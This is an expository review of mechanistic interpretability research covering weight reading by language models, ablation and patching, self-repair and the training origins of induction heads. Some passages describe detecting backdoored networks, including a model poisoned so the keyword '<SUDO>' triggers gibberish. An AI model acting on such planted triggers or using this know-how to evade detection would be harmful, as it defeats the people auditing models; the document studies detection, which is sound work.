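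The errors on mudstone are more worrying because the references seemed to work there. Flint tools that have dug soil develop a strong sheen. A mudstone digging tool had a rounded edge but no sheen, so Taipale concluded that it had worked dry hide. Nothing on the tool showed that the rule for flint was false of mudstone. A researcher who has learned what certain weights do in GPT-2 could make the same mistake with a model of a different design, and the wrong answer would look plausible.

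### A chip and a puzzle

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with 3,510 transistors. Engineers had designed the chip, so how it works was already known. As *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) recounts, they simulated the chip and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They then applied a wide range of popular methods to its structure and activity. Each method gave results strikingly similar to those from brains, but none explained how the chip works. Familiar-looking results are therefore weak evidence that a method has explained how a system works.

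Interpretability researchers can build their own test cases by planting a known algorithm in a network. One tool for this, Tracr (2023), translates programs written in a special language into the weights of a transformer, as Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Other tests start with a trained network. Stephen Casper published two such networks as challenges and asked people to infer the rule used to label their training data. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* reports that a team solved both challenges and, after submitting an early version, added interventions to test its account.

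The trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem when it published every weight of a hand-designed network and asked people to find out what the network did. The only example it gave was the input "vegetable dog", which produces an output of 0, as almost every other input does. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student called Alex solved it.

Alex saw at once that nobody had trained the network, because all its weights were whole numbers. He started with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. They take 16 numbers from the rest of the network and compare each one, $v$, with a stored number, $x$, by calculating

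$$\max(0,v-x-1)-2\max(0,v-x)+\max(0,v-x+1)$$

This equals 1 when $v=x$ and 0 for every other whole number. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all 16 numbers match. Alex had worked out what this part does almost entirely from its weights.

The rest of the network was much harder. Alex simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging those that only passed a value along, but a program that searched for an input with a nonzero output still didn't finish. He made progress only after considering how a person would design an interesting puzzle that someone could solve. He guessed that the network computed a hash function, which turns text into a number from which the text is very hard to recover. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and according to ChatGPT, common hash functions also work in 32 blocks. So he ran the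 network on some text, compared its internal values with the results of several hash functions, and found that MD5 matched.

The 16 stored numbers were the MD5 hash of a text that Alex still had to guess. The puzzle contained hints that the text was two English words, and he found them once he had a long enough list of words. He learned the final comparison, the repeated blocks and the stored hash from the weights. He relied on running the network, knowing about hash functions and guessing what the designer wanted for the rest.

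That last kind of guess also misled Alex. The network didn't compute MD5 correctly for inputs longer than 32 characters. He thought this might be a deliberate weakness he could exploit, and spent two days tracing it to an error in how the first few layers store the input's length. His account of the mechanism was correct, but he learned from writing to Jane Street that the fault was a mistake. He couldn't have determined this from the weights, because they would have been the same if someone had introduced the fault on purpose.

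### Language models that read weights

The Jane Street puzzle took Alex many days, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this kind of work. Kabra and colleagues, whose system for spotting backdoors appeared earlier, first trained a language model to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights. When the model had to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a score it could reach using only the block's input and ignoring its weights. The group then split the calculation into five steps and had the model do only the multiplications by weights, leaving the rest to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

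Their backdoor detector is less precise than its overall scores suggest. At a setting that catches 94% of networks with the simplest type of backdoor, it also flags 20% of clean ones. If 100 out of 10,000 networks had such a backdoor, the detector would correctly flag 94 networks and wrongly flag 1,980, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose model can read weights without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks that played video games, and it named all four games without tools. For one network with 17,253 weights, it answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence.

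Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, was less impressed. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object on one square of the game board, and the prompt specified which kind. Three lines of code can therefore turn the first layer into a map of the squares where each kind of object matters, and anyone who knows Pac-Man would recognise its maze in that map.

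Goworek and colleagues explain that the map is so clear because the weights for a square get no gradient and stay small if no object appears there during training. The map is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared, which makes it a good example of wear left by training. The group repeated the test with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and both named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both models fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using information in the weights.

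To test the models further, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra identified the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra correctly described moving hazards and a target on the bottom row, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets and called the game Frogger every time.

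The same pattern appears with image classifiers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters. One network sorted satellite pictures into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus described it as a classifier of animal photographs, like those in the well-known CIFAR-10 dataset. Opus correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees.

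Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Opus still used the weights to group the four vehicle outputs in their new positions. But the names came from memory, as with the two-pronged tools from Hemudu. Opus used the dataset's usual order, so it described the outputs for automobile, ship and truck as four-legged animals. It was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

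Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found a similar difference between questions about mechanism and questions about training. Kundu gave Opus the middle layers of three small language models and let it run calculations on them in Python. In all 15 runs, Opus's answer included the attention head that measurements had shown to copy text. Opus also said in all 15 runs that the model had been trained on English, but one of the three had been trained on computer code and another on romanized Japanese. In a similar task by Takehi and colleagues, Astra named the right language in all six attempts, so the weights do contain some evidence of the training language.

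The results on harmful behaviour are more limited. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of them poisoned so that the keyword "<SUDO>" made it write gibberish. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. It picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning was part of the original training, and in 7 of 10 when it came afterwards. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. Astra never identified the keyword, and for the model poisoned afterwards it mostly inferred, wrongly, that the model would stop writing early.

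### Does it help to see the weights?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the ability to see weights from the ability to calculate with them. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted one unusual relationship in the data, such as a risk that starts to rise once the level of some substance in the blood passes 6. Astra then had to write a simple model of what each network computed. It passed if its model included the planted relationship in the right direction and with at least half its actual strength.

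Without tools, Astra passed in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. It explained that it couldn't carry out the calculation it had planned, so it examined how the network behaved near one typical patient and assumed that the same held everywhere. With a tool for running calculations, it passed in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, including 12 runs where the tool hid the weights and gave it only the network's predictions.

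Seeing the weights therefore added no measurable benefit here. But these networks have only 20 inputs and their outputs change smoothly, so a model that can run them thousands of times will find most of what they do. It would be far less likely to find a secret keyword in a language model that way. Liu and Yang also asked only what each network computes as a whole. Astra would have needed access to the network's internals to say what one neuron contributes.

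### When there is nothing to find

A method that always finds a function will do well on every test where one exists. Some tests should therefore include cases with no function to find, just as a blind trial can include unused tools.

Kundu included 10 untrained networks, whose weights were still random, and Opus called all of them untrained. This is good but limited evidence. If Opus mistook a quarter of untrained networks for trained ones, it would still get all 10 right about 6% of the time.

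Shuffled networks are a harder test, perhaps because they keep the values from training but put them in a meaningless order. Opus did not notice when Ahmed shuffled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network. It correctly reported that the usual division between vehicles and animals was missing, but still guessed CIFAR-10 with 45% confidence and said the weights were evidence of natural colour images. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse in a test by Goworek and colleagues, answering "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks with a median confidence of 80%.

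Liu and Yang trained some networks on data with no planted relationship. When Astra could run calculations, it never reported a relationship of the kinds planted in other networks in 21 runs, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%. But it listed three to eight other "unexpected" relationships in each run. These were real but small irregularities in the networks, and Astra gave their sizes correctly. Someone who ignored the sizes could easily mistake them for discoveries about patients.

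Their study also shows that Evans's warning about forced guesses applies to machines. In one task, Astra had to find groups of patients whose predicted risk did not fit their other characteristics. One network had such a group, women farmers over 65, because Liu and Yang had altered the training data as though many of their deaths had gone unrecorded. Another task was to repair the network. Under an ordinary instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 such tasks, usually because the question had no single answer unless someone specified what to compare the patients with. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and always give its best estimate, and it declined none of the next 24.

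Forcing Astra to give an answer helped in one version of the search. It found the right group in two of three attempts and raised no false alarms about a network with unbiased data. But when the prompt also specified the comparison, Astra reported a distorted group in the unbiased network in all three attempts. Each time it had found that the network behaves irregularly for patients with a very low value on one blood test, which had nothing to do with unrecorded deaths. Liu and Yang learned how readily Astra reports a bias that isn't there only because they also tested the unbiased network.

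### Planted and learned mechanisms

Networks with planted mechanisms may be much easier to read than trained ones. Astra can write a network that plays Breakout, a game of breaking bricks with a bouncing ball, directly from the rules. Goworek and colleagues gave such a network to Opus and to a separate copy of Astra, which could analyse the weights in Python but not run the network. Each translated the network into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both models also found that the network works out where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

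This is close to a perfect score for inferring function from structure, but the network is unusually easy to interpret. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so its units behave like switches. A network trained to play the same game has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than 0.08. The models that translated Astra's network could use Python, whereas Astra had no tools when it misread the trained Whac-A-Mole network, so the networks' structure may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

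A test with a trained network avoids this problem, but then the organisers no longer know the whole answer. Liu and Yang knew what they had put into the data, but not what each network would learn from it. Networks that learned the planted rise in risk also learned that the same substance interacts with others in the blood, which was false of the simulated patients. Three networks trained on different samples from the same group of patients learned several of the same interactions, so an analyst could not have attributed them to chance in one training run. Liu and Yang could identify these interactions as by-products only because they had written the rules that generated the patients. They still didn't know which neurons produced the interactions, so they could not have marked an analyst's answer to that question.

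## What do interventions add to structure?

To find out which neurons produced the false interactions in Liu and Yang's networks, a researcher could change some neurons' activations and see whether the interactions change too. Interventions like this have corrected several functional claims that seemed well supported, but they can also mislead.

### Removing a part or replacing its activity

To ablate an attention head, a researcher runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by something uninformative. The drop in the correct token's score shows how much the model depended on the head. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text. The choice matters because zero may be far from anything the head normally produces. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language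 Models*, found that zeroing one head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's score even where the head's normal output had contributed positively to that score.

Activation patching replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with this example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part.
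2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If intervening on a part of a network changes the network's answer about where a landmark is, the part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Ablation removes everything the part contributes, whereas patching between two similar sentences changes only what differs between them. This makes patching better for finding out what information the part carries.

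Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if ablating it makes the behaviour worse. They call it sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when every connection outside it carries activations from a different input. In the earlier example of ten heads that do the same job, any three are sufficient but no single head is necessary. Barez and colleagues report that a small circuit is rarely both necessary and sufficient, and that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

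### From information to role

Hu and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers often run together. Suppose a model usually remembers to close a quotation:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A simple classifier can tell from the activations whether a quotation is open |
| The model uses the information | Changing it in the activations changes whether the model closes the quotation |
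| A head is causally relevant | Ablating the head makes the model forget to close quotations |
| The head has a particular role | Further tests show that it carries the position of the opening mark, rather than counting marks |

Hu and colleagues use a study of human vision to illustrate the difference between information being present and being used. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

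The last step, inferring a part's role from its causal relevance, is harder. Ablating a part changes the input to every later part of the network, so the result depends on how those parts respond as well as on what the ablated part was doing.

### Silencing part of a songbird's brain

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, as Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. In zebra finches, which learn a courtship song, a brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, the area that controls the song's timing. When the researchers injected a drug that silences Nif, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds.

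This seems to show that Nif helps to produce the song. But after the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the birds didn't sing for two days, and when they started again, their songs were much the same as before. Without singing, they couldn't have relearned the song by practising.

Otchy and colleagues suspected that HVC can produce the song without Nif, but that suddenly losing Nif's input disrupts HVC. If so, activity in HVC should fall when Nif is destroyed and then recover along with the song. They recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. As predicted, HVC's activity dropped at once and began to recover within hours, and by the second day the song had returned to its old form.

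Nif's role in adult song has been called "permissive", because the song normally depends on Nif's activity but not on any information from it. An area that supplies essential information has an "instructive" role, as Nif probably does when a young bird learns its song by imitation. Silencing Nif showed that it was causally relevant to adult song, but couldn't distinguish between these roles.

Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter*, a review of temporary and permanent brain lesions, describes two areas that can each trigger eye movements in primates. Destroying either one causes only passing problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. Someone who tested the areas separately might conclude that neither was important.

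### When other parts make up for the loss

A language model's later layers can offset an ablation within the same run, an effect that researchers call self-repair. Unlike the finches, the model can't recover over several days, because its weights stay fixed. Researchers first noticed self-repair in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one in this case. Ablating the three heads that seem most responsible reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all 11 together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

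Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in several families of models running on ordinary text. They compared how much a head added directly to the correct token's score with how much the score fell when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

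Perhaps 30% of the "self-repair" effect came from layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head often makes the numbers in the stream smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Enlarging the right token's score by 2%, for example, would raise it from 15 to 15.3. This can happen even if no part of the network is *for* repair, so the name "self-repair" suggests more about function than the measurement shows.

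Other cases look more like real backups. For example, one head might add 2 to a score, while a second adds whatever the first leaves short of 2. While the first head is working, the second adds nothing, and ablating it changes nothing, as would be true of a useless head. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual parts in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup head from a useless one. They therefore remove the main heads and measure how much more each remaining head matters.

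In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the known backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

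### Induction heads and learning from examples

Ablation also led researchers to revise a well-known claim about induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning. The researchers studied 34 models and found that induction heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improves. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they described the overall case as "preliminary and indirect".

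Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Researchers find function-vector heads with a form of patching. They record a head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then insert this average while the model processes prompts with shuffled example answers, and measure how much it raises the right answer's score.

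Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In their first ablations, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads made the models worse at learning from examples, though removing function-vector heads had a larger effect. The two groups are hard to separate because function-vector heads typically scored higher on the test for induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, so ablating the top tenth of scorers can also remove many function-vector heads.

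They therefore repeated the experiment, ablating induction heads while keeping the 2% of heads that scored highest as function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm.

The two studies also measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Their findings therefore don't refute the claim that induction heads help a model use a long text, but they show that this role is a poor guide to how large models learn a task from a few examples.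 On Cummins's account, induction heads can have a function in using long texts but not in learning from examples.

Later studies support the distinction but complicate both labels. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, but in the latter two, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that function-vector heads form even in models whose training discouraged copying. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that, in three Pythia models, some candidate function-vector heads make the right answer less likely.

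The set of induction heads may also be larger than it appears. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads using only their weights, then ablated the group that contained most of the known induction heads. This removed virtually all the model's ability to continue repeated random text, and the result held in six models. The five heads that behaved like induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the ability. Ablating the others one at a time had almost no effect, so in this case grouping heads by their weights identified a group that tests of single heads had missed.

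### A head that seemed to favour "bottom"

A common way to interpret a head is to calculate what its output adds directly to each token's score, as in the earlier formula for copying heads. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where this is misleading. Given the text "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", a four-layer model correctly predicted "bottom". According to the calculation, one head in the first layer favoured "bottom" over "top".

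If the head was using the text to choose the answer, it should stop raising the score of "bottom" when it receives a different text. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its apparent effect on the score hardly changed. The same test greatly changed other heads' contributions. The first head's output happened to point in a direction that raises the score of "bottom" regardless of the text.

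This output also had little effect on the final answer because later heads removed most of it. Six of the eight heads in the third layer together erased about 91% of it by writing roughly the opposite. In the calculation, these heads seemed to be opposing "bottom". To check that they were responding to the first head, the researchers removed that head's output from their input. About 91% of the first head's output then remained after the third layer's attention heads, compared with 12% normally.

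Janiak and colleagues call this "memory management", an idea Elhage and colleagues had suggested earlier: early parts write information to the residual stream, later parts use it, and other parts then clear it to make room. The experiments are good evidence of erasure, at least for one head in one small model. But they don't show that anything used the information before it was erased, or that the model benefits from the extra room. They therefore support the claim that these heads erase what an earlier head wrote better than they support the claim that the heads are for managing memory.

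### Patching a pathway the network doesn't use

Since a feature is often a direction in the activations, researchers sometimes patch a single direction instead of a whole part. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example has three neurons:

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

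This network copies its input $x$ through $h_3$. The first neuron varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, using a run with an input of 5. The sum $h_1+h_2$ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch makes up the difference by adding 2 to each of these neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\times2+1=5$, as if the input had been 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but the patch works by using the difference in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which is normally inactive. This is clear from the weights, because $h_1$ has no connection to the output and $h_2$ has none from the input.

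In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names Mary and John, although that layer contributes very little to the task. They argue that a similar mechanism could explain why researchers can change a fact a model reports by editing a layer that doesn't appear to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

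Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions and see them as discoveries about how networks distribute information across neurons. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that can't affect the output, patch what remains, and call the original result an illusion if most of the effect disappears. In the three-neuron network, $h_3$ carries the input, but this test leaves only 20% of its effect.

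The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, so it does better. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales what remains to full length, but this doesn't solve the problem, because both directions then keep their whole effect. The reply is right that the test can't be trusted in this example.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the patches to GPT-2's MLP layers switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. This weakens the evidence that such illusions are common in real models. But the three-neuron example shows that a successful patch doesn't establish what a network does on its own. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2 that they think does carry the order of the names, and they supported this with further experiments on the mechanism as well as the effect of the patch.

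### Making rival accounts disagree

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part supposedly performs, then predicting what an intervention should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. This is most useful when two accounts of the part predict different results.

In one experiment, mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity by itself, the halves might have depended on each other, or each might have been able to take over from the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. These results suggest that either half can keep the information and restore it to the other.

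In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied this approach to self-repair. On one account, a backup switches on only when the main part fails. On the other, the backup is a "counterweight" that always pushes against the main part, and removing the main part releases the pressure. Both accounts predict compensation after an ablation, so an ordinary ablation can't distinguish them.

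Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the signal for the answer. They weakened this signal in steps by setting the neurons to values ranging from their normal value (a dose of 1) to their value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (a dose of −1).

To see how the predictions differ, imagine a later neuron that lowers the right answer's score by 2 at a dose of 1 and raises it by 2 at a dose of −1. A counterweight should change steadily, while a backup that switches on only after the signal has gone should stay at −2 until the dose falls below 0:

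| Dose | Counterweight | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| ½ | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 81 later neurons and directions examined, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. Straight lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 Small's task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

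Ablating parts of a network can lower a word's score less than expected even without a backup mechanism. For example, McDougall and colleagues studied a copy-suppression head that lowers the score of a word that earlier parts already favour. Ablating those parts leaves the head with less to suppress, which offsets some of the drop in the score, even though the head is doing the same job as before.

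The result is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of the parts tested, but five doses are too few to rule out a gentle curve. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small didn't fit the pattern, so some of them may be real backups. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the four larger models on only one kind of question, and measured only the first token of the answer.

The weights alone predicted part of the result. Later parts tended to respond more strongly when their input weights more closely matched what the main neurons write, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But this measure has no sign, so an intervention was needed to show whether a part opposed or reinforced the main signal.

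## Does training history show what a mechanism is for?

Ablating an attention head shows what a finished network loses without it, but not why training produced it. Naomi Saphra thinks researchers who study only finished networks are prone to telling pleasing stories about what a mechanism is for. In her essay for The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans long believed a cuckoo's egg was an honour to the nesting bird, because it gave the bird a chance to show Christian hospitality. The nesting bird does feed the chick devotedly, but anyone who knows how cuckoos evolved can see that the cuckoo is exploiting it.

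Saphra argues that some structures in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. These structures helped earlier in training but no longer matter. Others may be side effects that never helped. As an example, she told Quanta Magazine about neurons, common in image classifiers, that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential.

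The opposing view is that researchers can learn what a part does now by studying the finished network, without knowing its training history, because the weights already determine what the part does. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the part is there.

Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions as well as observations of training, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. The most informative experiments therefore change the training and observe which parts of the network still form.

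### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a noun to its adjective. In ordinary training, this pattern appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve quickly on a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

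Some third change might have caused both events, so the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error on hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative one rewards it. The group trained three models in each condition and compared them after 100,000 steps:

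| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Error on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. This is better evidence than ablating it after training, because a trained network can depend on a part it never needed. Suppose an early part writes a useless signal and a later part learns to cancel it. Removing the early part then makes the output worse, although the network would have done just as well if neither part had formed.

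The pattern isn't essential, since the suppressed models still scored 0.67, when guessing would score 0.5. It also isn't clear that the pattern is specifically for grammar. A word's grammatical neighbours are often the best clues to what the word is, so the penalty makes useful information harder to reach for any purpose. The suppressed models were also worse at predicting hidden words and at a range of other language tasks.

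The last row of the table supports Saphra's suspicion that a natural and interpretable structure can hinder a model. Briefly suppressing the pattern slightly reduced the error, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another strategy, which emerged around step 6,000 in the suppressed models. Someone who examined only an ordinary finished model would find the grammatical heads but no sign of the strategy they had displaced.

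### Why induction heads form

If induction heads form because copying repeated text lowers the loss, few should form when copying doesn't lower it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested this by training two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, the loss excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the tokens. For instance, if "the Dursleys" had already appeared in a passage, the loss excluded "Dursleys" when it followed a later "the".

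In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on a standard test for induction. In the model with no reward for copying, only one did, and accuracy at continuing repeated random text was 66% lower. To check whether less training caused the difference, the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random in a third model. After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated text with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with no reward for copying.

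This is strong evidence that most induction heads arise because they lower the loss on repeated text, which is close to what a selected-effect function requires. The experiment also separated copying from other abilities that improve at about the same time. On 34 tasks that require learning from examples, such as naming a country's capital, the model with no reward for copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples contained the right answer, the model with no reward for copying averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The main comparison used one training run per condition, though two further pairs of runs showed similar trends.

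Another test of the explanation is to keep the reward for copying but have a different part of the model do the copying. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for this. At 1.7 billion parameters, they formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The earlier calculation with two competing parts would predict this, because once one part has removed an error, training does less to strengthen the others.

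Traces of induction can appear without training rewarding them, however. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports an experiment in which activations from a partly trained model, recording the token before each position, were inserted into a network with random weights. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but these heads had never been trained, so a reward for copying can't have shaped them. Networks have other uses for information about the previous token, and a weak tendency towards induction may be a by-product of having it.

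A head can also arise because of copying without becoming important to the finished model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, into the training text and gradually phased them out. In their two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, and there were slightly more of them. But removing the strongest induction heads from the smallest model lowered its score on simple tasks with examples by 4.9%, compared with 22.6% for a model trained on ordinary text. At a billion parameters, the drops were 14.5% and 19.5%, respectively.

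Sabry and Belz suggest that the repeated sequences brought extra heads into use early in training, and that these heads then remained as backups. They examined only the finished models, so they couldn't check this. Their measurements are also noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17%.

### Old parts with new jobs

Snapshots from training can show that a part of a network used to do something else. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads and gradually stopped doing so, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

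Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs and score lower for induction as their attention becomes more varied. Induction doesn't seem to be a necessary step, though, because function-vector heads also form when training discourages copying.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced a change of role in more detail. In each example, a two-layer network received two labelled handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled character of the same kind as one of them, and had to supply the missing label. Each kind of character had the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label next to the matching character or use the label it had learned in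 training.

To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels. Early in training, the network gave the label next to the matching character, as an induction head would. Later it gave the label it had learned in training, but it could do this only if that label appeared in the sequence, because it found the label there and copied it.

The induction heads in the second layer went on copying labels, but changes in the first layer led them to copy different ones. Singh and colleagues took snapshots from throughout training and replaced the second layer in each with the one from the end. In snapshots taken after the induction heads had first formed, this made little difference to the network's behaviour. Heads in the first layer, however, had stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead.

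Whether these heads changed their function depends on how narrowly we describe it. We can describe them as copying a label from the sequence throughout training, but as learning the label from the sequence only in the earlier stage. The network kept its early strategy when it was trained on data in which the matching character was an exact copy rather than a different drawing of the same character.

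Conversely, Barez and colleagues report that an algorithm can persist through training while the components that implement it change. An explanation that is correct for one snapshot may therefore be wrong for the next.

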